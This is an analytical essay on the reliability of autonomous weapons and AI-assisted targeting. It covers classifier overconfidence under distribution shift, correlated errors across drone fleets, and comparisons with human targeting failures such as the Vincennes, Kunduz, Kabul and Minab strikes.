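Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, measured how far models' confidence differs from their accuracy. They tested 16 image models, many of them built for satellite images, on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clean images to 34 percent under moderate cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest cloud. Under the worst motion blur, it was still 47 percent. Almost all of the models became overconfident, and more so as the images got worse.

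The 15 percent figure is less bad than it looks, because the heaviest cloud covered the whole image and a human analyst might have done badly too. But an analyst would have reported that she couldn't see the ground, while the models' average confidence stayed far above their accuracy.

Models trained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident under these distortions than models trained on ordinary photographs. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the satellite models' internal representations change too little when an image deteriorates, so the models' confidence hardly changes. The evidence for this hypothesis is only a correlation. If it is right, the specialized model that an army would naturally choose could give less warning of its errors.

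### Whether software can detect unfamiliar images

A second program could be added to recognize unfamiliar input and stop the weapon from firing, but the six that Almansour and Tonguz tested, which judge one image at a time, often failed to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Given one of each, the programs ranked the unfamiliar image as stranger 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When set to classify 95 percent of one group correctly, they misclassified 83 to 88 percent of the other. Depending on which group was misclassified, a weapon with such a program would either accept most unfamiliar images or refuse to act on most familiar ones.

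One of these programs used the raw numbers from before the softmax conversion, which should help if the conversion hides the problem. It performed about as well as a program that used the final scores (0.726 against 0.724). The raw numbers evidently contain little usable warning either, at least in this test.

The classifier was still right on 84 percent of the unfamiliar set, and a program can fail to detect a harmless change, so these results don't mean that the classifier was wrong on most of the images that got through. A weapon needs a warning when it is likely to be wrong, which isn't quite the same as a warning that something is new. Lehmann and colleagues tested this more directly by checking whether a model could avoid errors by declining to answer when its confidence was low. Under severe distortion it couldn't, because too many of the wrong answers came with high confidence. Two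 standard corrections for overconfidence, rescaling the raw numbers and averaging several models, did not counteract the effect. A third method roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

A weapon faces a harder version of the problem, because it should still recognize a familiar tank in snow but not classify a type of vehicle it was not trained on. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which mixes altered images of familiar objects with images of new kinds of object. Most methods scored between 50 and 69, where guessing would score 50. The best reached about 80 by checking an object's parts and how they fit together. But the full version of this method processes roughly one image per second, which may be too slow for a drone closing on a moving vehicle, and the fast version scored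 only 68.

Programs that compare a whole batch of images with the training data work much better. In Almansour and Tonguz's main test, one of them reliably detected the new collection from batches of just 16 images, though others needed more. A commander could use such a program after a reconnaissance flight to find out whether a region is unfamiliar. But it can't determine whether the one truck in front of a weapon is unusual, and a warning that comes only after the weapon has fired at 16 trucks is too late.

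### What a careful deployer would do

The deployer usually knows when it has moved the weapon to a new country, so it doesn't need software to detect the change. Before arming the weapon, it can collect local images in different weather and from the altitudes where the weapon will fly. Many of these images should show civilian vehicles, because they matter most for wrongful engagements and an army looking for tanks might neglect to photograph them.

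Pictures of enemy equipment are harder to get. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes using an image generator to add camouflage to pictures of 15 classes of military vehicle, because real images of camouflaged ones are scarce. Artificial pictures can fill only the gaps in training data that engineers know about.

The deployer should then test the weapon on local images that it kept out of training. If the weapon wrongly flags none of 150 randomly chosen civilian vehicles, the deployer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of such errors is below 2 percent. But a rate of 2 percent made half of the alarms false in the city example. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent would require testing about 3,000 civilian vehicles without an error. Methods that estimate accuracy without local labels cannot replace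 this test. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of them on 29 datasets and found that they worked on some shifts, such as artificial distortions, but not reliably on complex real ones.

The test also has to measure whether a model can tell military vehicles from civilian ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated public models on a new military dataset but merged tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class so that it could include models trained on civilian data. That is reasonable for a study of detection, but a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell a tank from a bus.

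The deployer should repeat these tests after each move and each software update, because retraining for snow might make a model worse in forests. A new place can also cause errors that no earlier test revealed. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, which covers a UNIDIR report by Arthur Holland Michel, gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people.

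Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. UNIDIR notes that some states would rather handle autonomous weapons through national procedures like these than through new restrictions.

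That position is convincing only if states repeat the review. Article 36 was written in the 1970s, when a weapon that passed would behave much the same way ten years later. A drone with a retrained classifier has the same airframe and warhead but may select different targets, so there is a good case for treating it as a new weapon. The case is weaker when an army moves an unchanged drone to a new country, because no one has developed or acquired anything. The duty to take precautions in attack is a firmer basis for requiring new tests in that situation, since a commander can hardly claim to have taken feasible steps to verify targets if she relies on accuracy figures from another continent. She also has to know where the figures came from. ARI proposes that, before awarding a contract, the US government require a document describing the system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate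 uses.

Finally, the deployer can limit where and when the weapon operates. In the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says people in the US military have suggested to her an idea for a war in the Pacific. Commanders would mark off an area of sea, give civilian ships time to leave and treat whatever remained as hostile. The algorithms would only have to detect that something was there, not identify it.

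Warning civilian vessels to leave an area takes advantage of label shift. If nearly every vessel that remains is military, even a weapon with a mediocre classifier will seldom hit a civilian one. This protection depends on the warning rather than the classifier, and a fishing boat that misses the warning because its radio is broken is still civilian. The method also works poorly on land, where people can't always leave their homes. Limits on weather and flight time are more widely useful, because they keep the weapon closer to the conditions it was tested in and leave less time for the situation to change after launch.

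### Whether soldiers adapt faster

Soldiers misread new places too. A soldier on his first tour abroad might take celebratory gunfire at a wedding for an attack, or a farmer's irrigation pipe for a mortar. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that an army has a duty to prepare both its soldiers and its software for a new theater, and that it often prepares its soldiers badly.

Soldiers have two advantages when they first arrive. They know they are somewhere new, so they can be more cautious or ask someone who has been there longer. They can also learn from a single sentence. If a sergeant tells her squad that local farmers carry long metal pipes on their shoulders, the squad can take this into account on the next patrol. To teach a conventional classifier the same thing, someone has to collect and label many pictures of farmers with pipes, retrain the model and test it again.

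Retraining can be quick with enough money and urgency. Manson says that contractors retrained Maven's algorithms overnight during the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, although gathering the images took longer. After an update, every copy of the model has the improvement, but soldiers take much of what they have learned home with them at the end of a tour, and their replacements may repeat their mistakes. Over a war of several years, a well-maintained model might therefore adapt better than a force that replaces its people every few months.

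Soldiers probably have the advantage over autonomous weapons in the first days of a war. Manson points out that this is also when an army would most want the speed that AI offers. An army that waits for local images and new tests will have to fight through those days without its autonomous weapons, or use them only in places that resemble their training data.

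## How one perception flaw spreads through a fleet

When one soldier mistakes an irrigation pipe for a mortar, the soldier in the next valley may well get it right. But if a classifier has learned to confuse the two, every drone that carries a copy will tend to confuse them. The drones' errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together, because they share a cause.

### How weapons come to share a flaw

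A perception flaw spreads most directly through identical weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. An army installs a model's weights by copying one file onto every drone, and two copies of the model that receive the same image produce the same output. No two drones in the field receive exactly the same image, but a flaw triggered by snow or a type of roof can affect any drone that flies over either.

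Flaws in ordinary software spread in the same way. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the first deployment of F-22 fighter jets to the Pacific. When eight of the jets crossed the international date line, the onboard computers on all eight shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed what the software would do at the date line.

Weapons whose models have different weights can still share a flaw if those models were trained on the same data. Pictures of enemy equipment are scarce, so companies that supply the same army will probably train on many of the same ones. If nearly all of those pictures show tanks on dirt, each company's model can learn to rely on the dirt to recognize a tank. Labeling mistakes spread the same way. If an analyst marks a crane truck as a missile launcher, every model trained on that picture learns from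 the wrong label.

A flaw can also spread through a shared base model. Developers often take a model that someone else has trained on a huge general dataset and fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of their own images. Fine-tuning corrects the mistakes that those images expose but can leave others in place. Opposing armies could therefore share a flaw if both started from the same public model.

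Shared updates can introduce a new flaw into weapons that used to work well. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that target-recognition models need continuous updates with battlefield data because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. Each update replaces a model the army has tested with one it has tested less. When contractors retrain a model overnight, as they did for Project Maven, they have little time to check what else has changed.

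### From a shared flaw to shared deaths

A perception flaw shared by a thousand drones causes many deaths only if many of them meet the condition that triggers it before someone notices the flaw and stops the drones. A rough estimate of the toll is the number of drones searching for targets, multiplied by how often each one meets that condition and by how long it takes to stop them.

Suppose 300 drones, each carrying several missiles, are searching a region, and their classifier mistakes any truck with a wet tarpaulin for a missile launcher. Each drone passes such a truck about once in 30 hours, so the fleet attacks about ten of them an hour. If the commander halts the drones after six minutes, they will have attacked about one truck by mistake, but if she takes five hours to halt them, they will have attacked about 50.

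The condition may also reach every unit at the same moment, as when rain covers a whole region. The F-22s failed together because they crossed the date line together. If they had crossed several hours apart, the first failure could have warned the other pilots.

### The mathematics of correlated errors

Let *N* be the number of engagements and *p* the probability that any one of them is an error. Let *ρ* (rho) be the average correlation between pairs of engagements, which is 0 if an error in one tells us nothing about the others and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. The average number of errors is *Np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, is:

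variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

This follows from counting each engagement as 1 if it is an error and 0 if it is not. Each engagement has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so *N* of them contribute *Np*(1 − *p*). Each engagement also has a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*) with each of the *N* − 1 others, which adds *N*(*N* − 1)*ρp*(1 − *p*). Adding the two terms gives the formula.

For 1,000 engagements with an error probability of 1 percent, the average is 10 errors. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, depends heavily on the correlation:

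| Correlation *ρ* | Chance that a second engagement is an error if a first one is | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 31.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 99.5 |

If the errors are independent, the total number of errors in 1,000 engagements will nearly always fall between about 4 and 16. Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.1, totals above 40 are no longer surprising. The effect grows with the size of the fleet, since a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the standard deviation by ten for 1,000 engagements but by only about 1.4 for ten.

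Two patterns of error can have nearly the same average and standard deviation but very different worst days. Suppose a force makes 1,000 engagements a day. Its weapons might make no errors on ten days out of eleven, then 110 errors on the eleventh, when it rains. Or they might make 9 errors on every ordinary day but fail in all 1,000 engagements on one day in a thousand. Both patterns average about 10 errors a day, with a correlation of about 0.1 between engagements and a standard deviation of 31 or 32. An army would discover the problem with rain within weeks, but it could fight for two years without seeing the other failure. During that time, its records would make the weapon look slightly better than it was.

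Correlation also makes tests less informative. For estimating an error rate, *N* trials with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. If the correlation is 0.1, then 1,000 trials on one range in one week are equivalent to about ten independent trials. An engineer who needs 3,000 error-free trials to show that errors are rare therefore can't run them all in the same place and weather.

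Nobody seems to have published a value of *ρ* for a real weapon, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The true figure would vary with how the army uses the weapon, because two drones over the same town on the same morning operate in much more similar conditions than two drones in different countries, even if all four have identical model weights.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Two Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft within two weeks in 2003, and Scharre's account suggests that the errors had different causes rather than a shared flaw. The battery that hit the British Tornado had misclassified a real aircraft. The battery that hit the US Navy F/A-18 was responding to a false ballistic missile track. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the track, perhaps because the Army had arranged its radars in an unusual way. The operator switched the battery to "ready" without realizing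 or remembering that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. Investigators never established why the missile hit the F/A-18. It may have locked on to the jet only because the jet was nearby.

Scharre's account differs from the report that Brookings quotes, in which the Patriot misidentified the F/A-18 itself and the operator approved the attack. If Scharre is right, the battery may never have classified the F/A-18 at all, and only the Tornado shootdown, which killed two people, clearly began with a misidentified aircraft.

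The batteries did share weaknesses. The friend-or-foe system that should have protected the Tornado had performed poorly in many training exercises, according to a Defense Science Board report that Scharre quotes, and the Army had not fixed it. An internal Army investigation also criticized Patriot crews in general for "trusting the system without question". The sixty batteries sent to Iraq had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, but they fired in only 11 engagements, two of which brought down friendly aircraft. The shared weaknesses rarely led to a death because a shootdown required several things to go wrong at once. Even so, Army investigators called the rate of 2 in 11 unacceptable.

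### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a close civilian parallel, because one company installs the same software on all its cars. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward at an odd angle when a Waymo taxi hit the pickup. A few minutes later, before anyone could react to the first collision, another Waymo taxi running the same software hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo later recalled the software, which it said had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

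Every car in the fleet of Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had a software flaw that caused harm only once. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The software misclassified the impact as a collision from the side, so after stopping, the taxi pulled over toward the curb and dragged her along the road. The flaw was rarely triggered because a person is rarely under the front of a car. Cruise recalled the software across its fleet.

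These cases support the claim that one fault can exist in every vehicle at once. They are weaker evidence about how many people such a fault would kill in war, where many weapons may search the same area and are designed to attack.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Much of what is publicly known comes from a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, according to the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

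The Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drones were autonomous mainly because they had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, and none transmitted radio signals. Investigators found the same small computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars, inside Molniya drones that struck the city. Ukrainian officials said they could read the data on one of these computers because it was not encrypted. The computer held terrain images that the drone could use to stay on course, and code that reportedly showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognize.

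Officials showed reporters the wrecks of two such drones, each with the Nvidia computer inside. Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun deploying the autonomous Molniya in large numbers in the region.

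Drones with the same computer may run different models, since a Jetson Orin runs whatever software its owner installs. Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The code listing target types is better evidence of a common design, although nobody has shown publicly that all six drones carried the same version.

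There is also no proof that the drone misidentified anything. Operators had reportedly programmed it to fly to that gas station and select a target on arrival, and investigators believe it selected the propane tanks. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) recounts that the drone then hit a wall and exploded before reaching them, scattering shrapnel. If that is right, the classifier may have identified the tanks correctly. The drone failed to get around a building because of a navigation fault, and humans chose to send it to a gas station.

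The strike is therefore evidence that Russia is already using autonomous weapons built to a shared design, but not that a shared misidentification has killed anyone. It also suggests how a fleet could repeat an error unrelated to perception. If a developer makes propane tanks a target category, every drone given that category will search for them, and better recognition will only help it find more.

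### Scharre's argument about scale

Scharre argues that autonomous weapons carry a different level of risk because they can do so much damage before an operator can intervene. He begins with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system with tightly linked parts, one failure quickly sets off others, and the people in charge may not understand what is happening until it is over. Such accidents are rare but, given enough time, inevitable. UNIDIR uses the same theory to argue that even teams of people and machines could not reliably prevent accidents with autonomous weapons.

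Since nobody can rule out failure, Scharre asks how much harm a weapon could do once it starts to fail. He compares four anti-radar weapons and supposes they all have the same sensor and the same flaw.

- The HARM, an existing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. A flawed one has little time to find a wrong target, and the crew can decline to fire another.
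- The Harpy, also real, circles for more than two and a half hours looking for any radar. It can destroy only one target, but the operator may be unable to call back those already in the air.
- A hypothetical drone searches a wide area and asks a person to approve each attack, so the person can stop it after one mistake.
- The same hypothetical drone without the approval step could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

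Scharre then adds up the possible damage from all weapons of that type in operation, because a flaw in one is likely to be in the others. Even if autonomous weapons fail less often than human-controlled ones, a whole fleet failing together could kill many civilians or friendly soldiers. He thinks variety protects human forces from this, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. According to CSIS, one advantage of automatic recognition is that it depends less on operators' fatigue, stress and differences in skill. Both may be right, because removing the variation among operators could lower the average number of errors while making the remaining ones happen at the same time.

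Scharre compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that need a person's approval, not with soldiers who identify targets by eye. His argument therefore supports keeping a person in control more directly than it supports the claim that machines are worse than soldiers. The need for approval also didn't prevent the attack on the Tornado, because the attackers accepted the machine's classification. Scharre acknowledges this kind of failure and claims only that a person can limit the damage by stopping the attacks that would follow.

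Correlation also leaves the average unchanged. Suppose soldiers average 10 wrongful engagements in 1,000, independently of each other, and a weapon averages 5 with a correlation of 0.1. The weapon's standard deviation is about 22, so it will sometimes do far worse than the soldiers ever would, but over a long war it will still make about half as many errors. A critic who accepts those figures has to make the separate moral argument that clustered deaths are worse than the same number scattered. A critic can also doubt the figures, since an average measured before the first mass failure doesn't include that failure.

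### Whether corrections spread as fast as flaws

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that corrections reach the whole fleet too, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one and then train their replacements. A flaw that causes 50 wrongful engagements in one afternoon and never recurs does less harm than a human habit that causes one a week for five years, or 260 in total.

This reply is strong when the deployer can see mistakes and reach its machines to fix them. Waymo knew about both collisions in Phoenix and had updated its whole fleet about a month later. According to Scharre, the Army also corrected the Patriot's problems in both the equipment and the crews' training.

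A weapon that flies without a radio link and destroys itself on impact may leave the army that launched it with no record of a mistake. The army learns that the drone didn't come back, as expected, and might count the attack as a success. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators recovered the drones' code and reconstructed what had happened, but they had no reason to help Russia's engineers. Even if an army learns of a wrongful attack, it still has to find the cause, which is often difficult in a trained model.

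Hasty corrections can create new dangers. Within days of the Tornado's loss, the Army began keeping Patriot batteries across the fleet on standby so that they would not fire automatically. A crew facing an apparent missile then had to switch its battery to "ready", and one such switch led to the launch that killed the F/A-18's pilot.

A software update that corrects one flaw can introduce another, and the faster an army distributes the update, the faster the new flaw spreads. The army can reduce this risk by installing the update on a few drones and waiting a week before updating the others, but the others then keep the old flaw for another week.

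An army can limit the damage by halting launches, even before it has diagnosed the flaw. This works well for single-use drones, since each can attack only once and the possible damage depends mostly on how many are already in the air. Russia reportedly sent its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves. To limit the harm from an unknown flaw, an army could keep the first wave small and examine what it hit before launching more, although the enemy would have that time to prepare.

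## Whether human targeting errors are also systematic and hard to explain

Soldiers think separately, but they share briefings, databases and fears, so their targeting errors can be systematic. Scharre is therefore only partly right that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Human errors can also be hard to explain, since psychologists have found that people often give false reasons for their own choices. Many critics of autonomous weapons assume that a soldier who makes a mistake can explain it, which is also only partly right.

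### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving toward them, and the captain ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

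According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's recorded sensor data showed the airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial air route and sending a civilian identification signal. Yet several crew members reported that it was descending, and later remembered it that way. The mistake seems to have begun with one operator, who reported a brief signal of a kind that Iranian military aircraft used. Fogarty's team thought he had probably picked it up from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Once the people around him had heard "F-14", they interpreted later readings to fit that label, which is the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin hopes robots will avoid.

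This case supports Arkin, since the machine's data were right and the people misread them. It also shows that human errors can be correlated. Several trained people made the same mistake within minutes because they had all heard the same false report. But the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, who was tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat. He had an easier job because his ship was not in the gun battle.

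### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. Its crew was supposed to attack a building several hundred meters away that the Taliban had seized.

US Central Command published its investigation the following April. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at the aircraft, so they moved to a more distant orbit. From there, the coordinates they had been given pointed their sensors at an empty field. They looked nearby for a large building that matched a description radioed from the ground, and chose the hospital. The American commander on the ground, who could see neither building, accepted their choice. When the aircraft came closer, the coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept targeting the hospital because it seemed to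 fit the description better.

The hospital was on the military's list of places not to strike. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and a broken data link kept them from receiving it in flight. About a minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched a protected site.

A human targeting error can be understandable at every step and still look senseless as a whole. In this case, a person can imagine trusting a description over coordinates that have just pointed at a field, but the result was an attack on a known hospital, which nobody with the list in front of them would have approved.

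### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On August 26, 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US analysts were looking for a second attacker and had been told to expect that the attacker might use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one by drone for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The analysts saw him and his colleagues load containers of water into the car and believed the containers held explosives. When Ahmadi got home, a missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

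Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the Pentagon, attributed it largely to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. The analysts correctly identified the white Corolla and the containers but misjudged their significance. Video also showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time.

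White Corollas are common in Kabul, so the description fit many innocent drivers. The same problem made half of a classifier's alarms around a city false, and the analysts seem to have given it too little weight. A different team with the same briefing could easily have made the same mistake.

Officials also explained the strike badly. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, called it "righteous", and the Pentagon pointed to a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried a bomb. The Pentagon admitted the error only after reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements that day.

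### The Minab school, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The casualty monitor Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school building was once inside the base's perimeter, but a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

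The fullest account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which relied on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to Torpey's (2026) summary of it, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, US databases still listed the compound as a military site years after the wall went up. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who prepared the opening attack therefore began with the old label. They entered the site into the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that the US military uses to combine intelligence and propose targets, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day.

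Several people could have caught the error after that, but they were all working from the same record. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90 percent of bad targets. If they check independently, only one bad target in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all look up the same database entry, a wrong entry gets past all of them.

An independent check was possible. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, and the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. But US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to confirm them further. The staff responsible for reducing civilian harm had also shrunk by roughly 90 percent across the Defense Department, and from ten people to one at Central Command. None of these staff reviewed the site before the launch.

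The Minab strike resulted from bad intelligence rather than a perception error, because in this account nobody looked at the school and mistook it for a barracks. One bad record can cause errors across a whole force, much as one flawed model can across a fleet of autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon sent to the same coordinates would have had the same false information, although one trained to recognize schools might not have fired.

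The habit behind the error, relying on outdated imagery, may be widespread. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting who had called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that the habit was common and that the attack was a failure of basic targeting standards. If he is right, people had been making errors of this kind before any software recommended targets to them.

### What Maven did at Minab

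Reports broadly agree that the label was outdated. In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, but investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. There is little doubt that American forces were using Maven in the war, and a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter.

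It is less clear how much Maven contributed. Bloomberg's sources said some personnel at Central Command trusted it too much and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in a different program from Maven. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because adding warnings would do little if officials were already ignoring them.

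Nobody has reported that Maven ordered the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was his own assessment. The investigators also considered other AI tools. According to The New York Times, Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Pentagon had not published its findings as of late October.

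A separate investigation by a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). On Minab, the mission concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond mere negligence". Torpey describes the crime it named as launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes it as making a civilian object the object of an attack. Either way, the mission did not accept an outdated record as an excuse.

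### How often misidentification kills civilians

Four notorious cases can't show how common such errors are, and official records are unreliable. The journalist Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war in Iraq and Syria, and described them in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). The military listed misidentification as a factor in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Those sites may not have been typical, but the gap suggests the military often failed to notice that it had hit the wrong people.

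Showing that a weapon errs less often than soldiers do requires a reliable estimate of soldiers' error rate. If the official rate is several times too low, a weapon that errs less often than soldiers could appear to err more often.

### Seeing what one expects

Decades of research support Said's explanation for the Kabul strike. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sets that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one, because the others had mostly not tried sets that would have shown their guess was wrong. The analysts in the Kabul strike had a similar problem, because loading heavy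 containers into a car was consistent with both transporting a bomb and taking water home.

Expectation also changes how experts read an image. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly matched a man to a bombing. Although the sample was very small, four of the five changed their earlier judgment of the same prints.

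Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger, describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* how this can happen in battle. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in on his platoon. His snipers then reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. If the snipers and gunners already expected the enemy there, their reports may well have been less independent than they seemed. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

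### Racial bias in decisions to shoot

Some human errors fall more heavily on one group of people. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues had people play a video game in which Black and white men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. Players had a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot. They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When they had less time, race also affected their mistakes.

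The players could tell guns from phones about equally well whatever the man's race, but they needed less evidence to shoot if he was Black. In classifier terms, they had a lower threshold for Black men. Christian Unkelbach and colleagues (2008) found a similar effect in Australia, where students were more likely to shoot at figures wearing Muslim headgear. That scenario is closer to the situation of Western soldiers in Iraq or Afghanistan.

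The effect is real but small, and it may not carry over to trained people. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin (2015) combined 42 studies and found small differences in reaction time and threshold. Correll and colleagues (2007) found that police officers showed the bias in their speed but much less in their final decisions. Lois James and colleagues (2016) used a more realistic simulator and found the opposite bias: officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones. This doesn't settle whether the effect carries over, because officers who know researchers are watching may behave more carefully than they do on patrol.

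A small bias can still do a lot of damage if most of an army shares it, because soldiers' random mistakes tend to cancel out, while mistakes in the same direction add up however many soldiers there are. A classifier can have the same kind of bias if its training pictures show men in one style of clothing mostly as fighters. The bias is easier to measure in a classifier because engineers can show it the same scene thousands of times and change only the clothes.

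### Whether people know why they erred

People can nearly always give a reason for a mistake, but the reason may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. When asked why, they cited qualities like the knit or the weave. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

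Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own choices as an outsider would, by thinking of what could plausibly have caused them. This would explain why human errors seem so easy to understand. The person who made the mistake and the person hearing about it have the same ideas about what misleads people, so the explanation sounds right to both, whether or not it is true.

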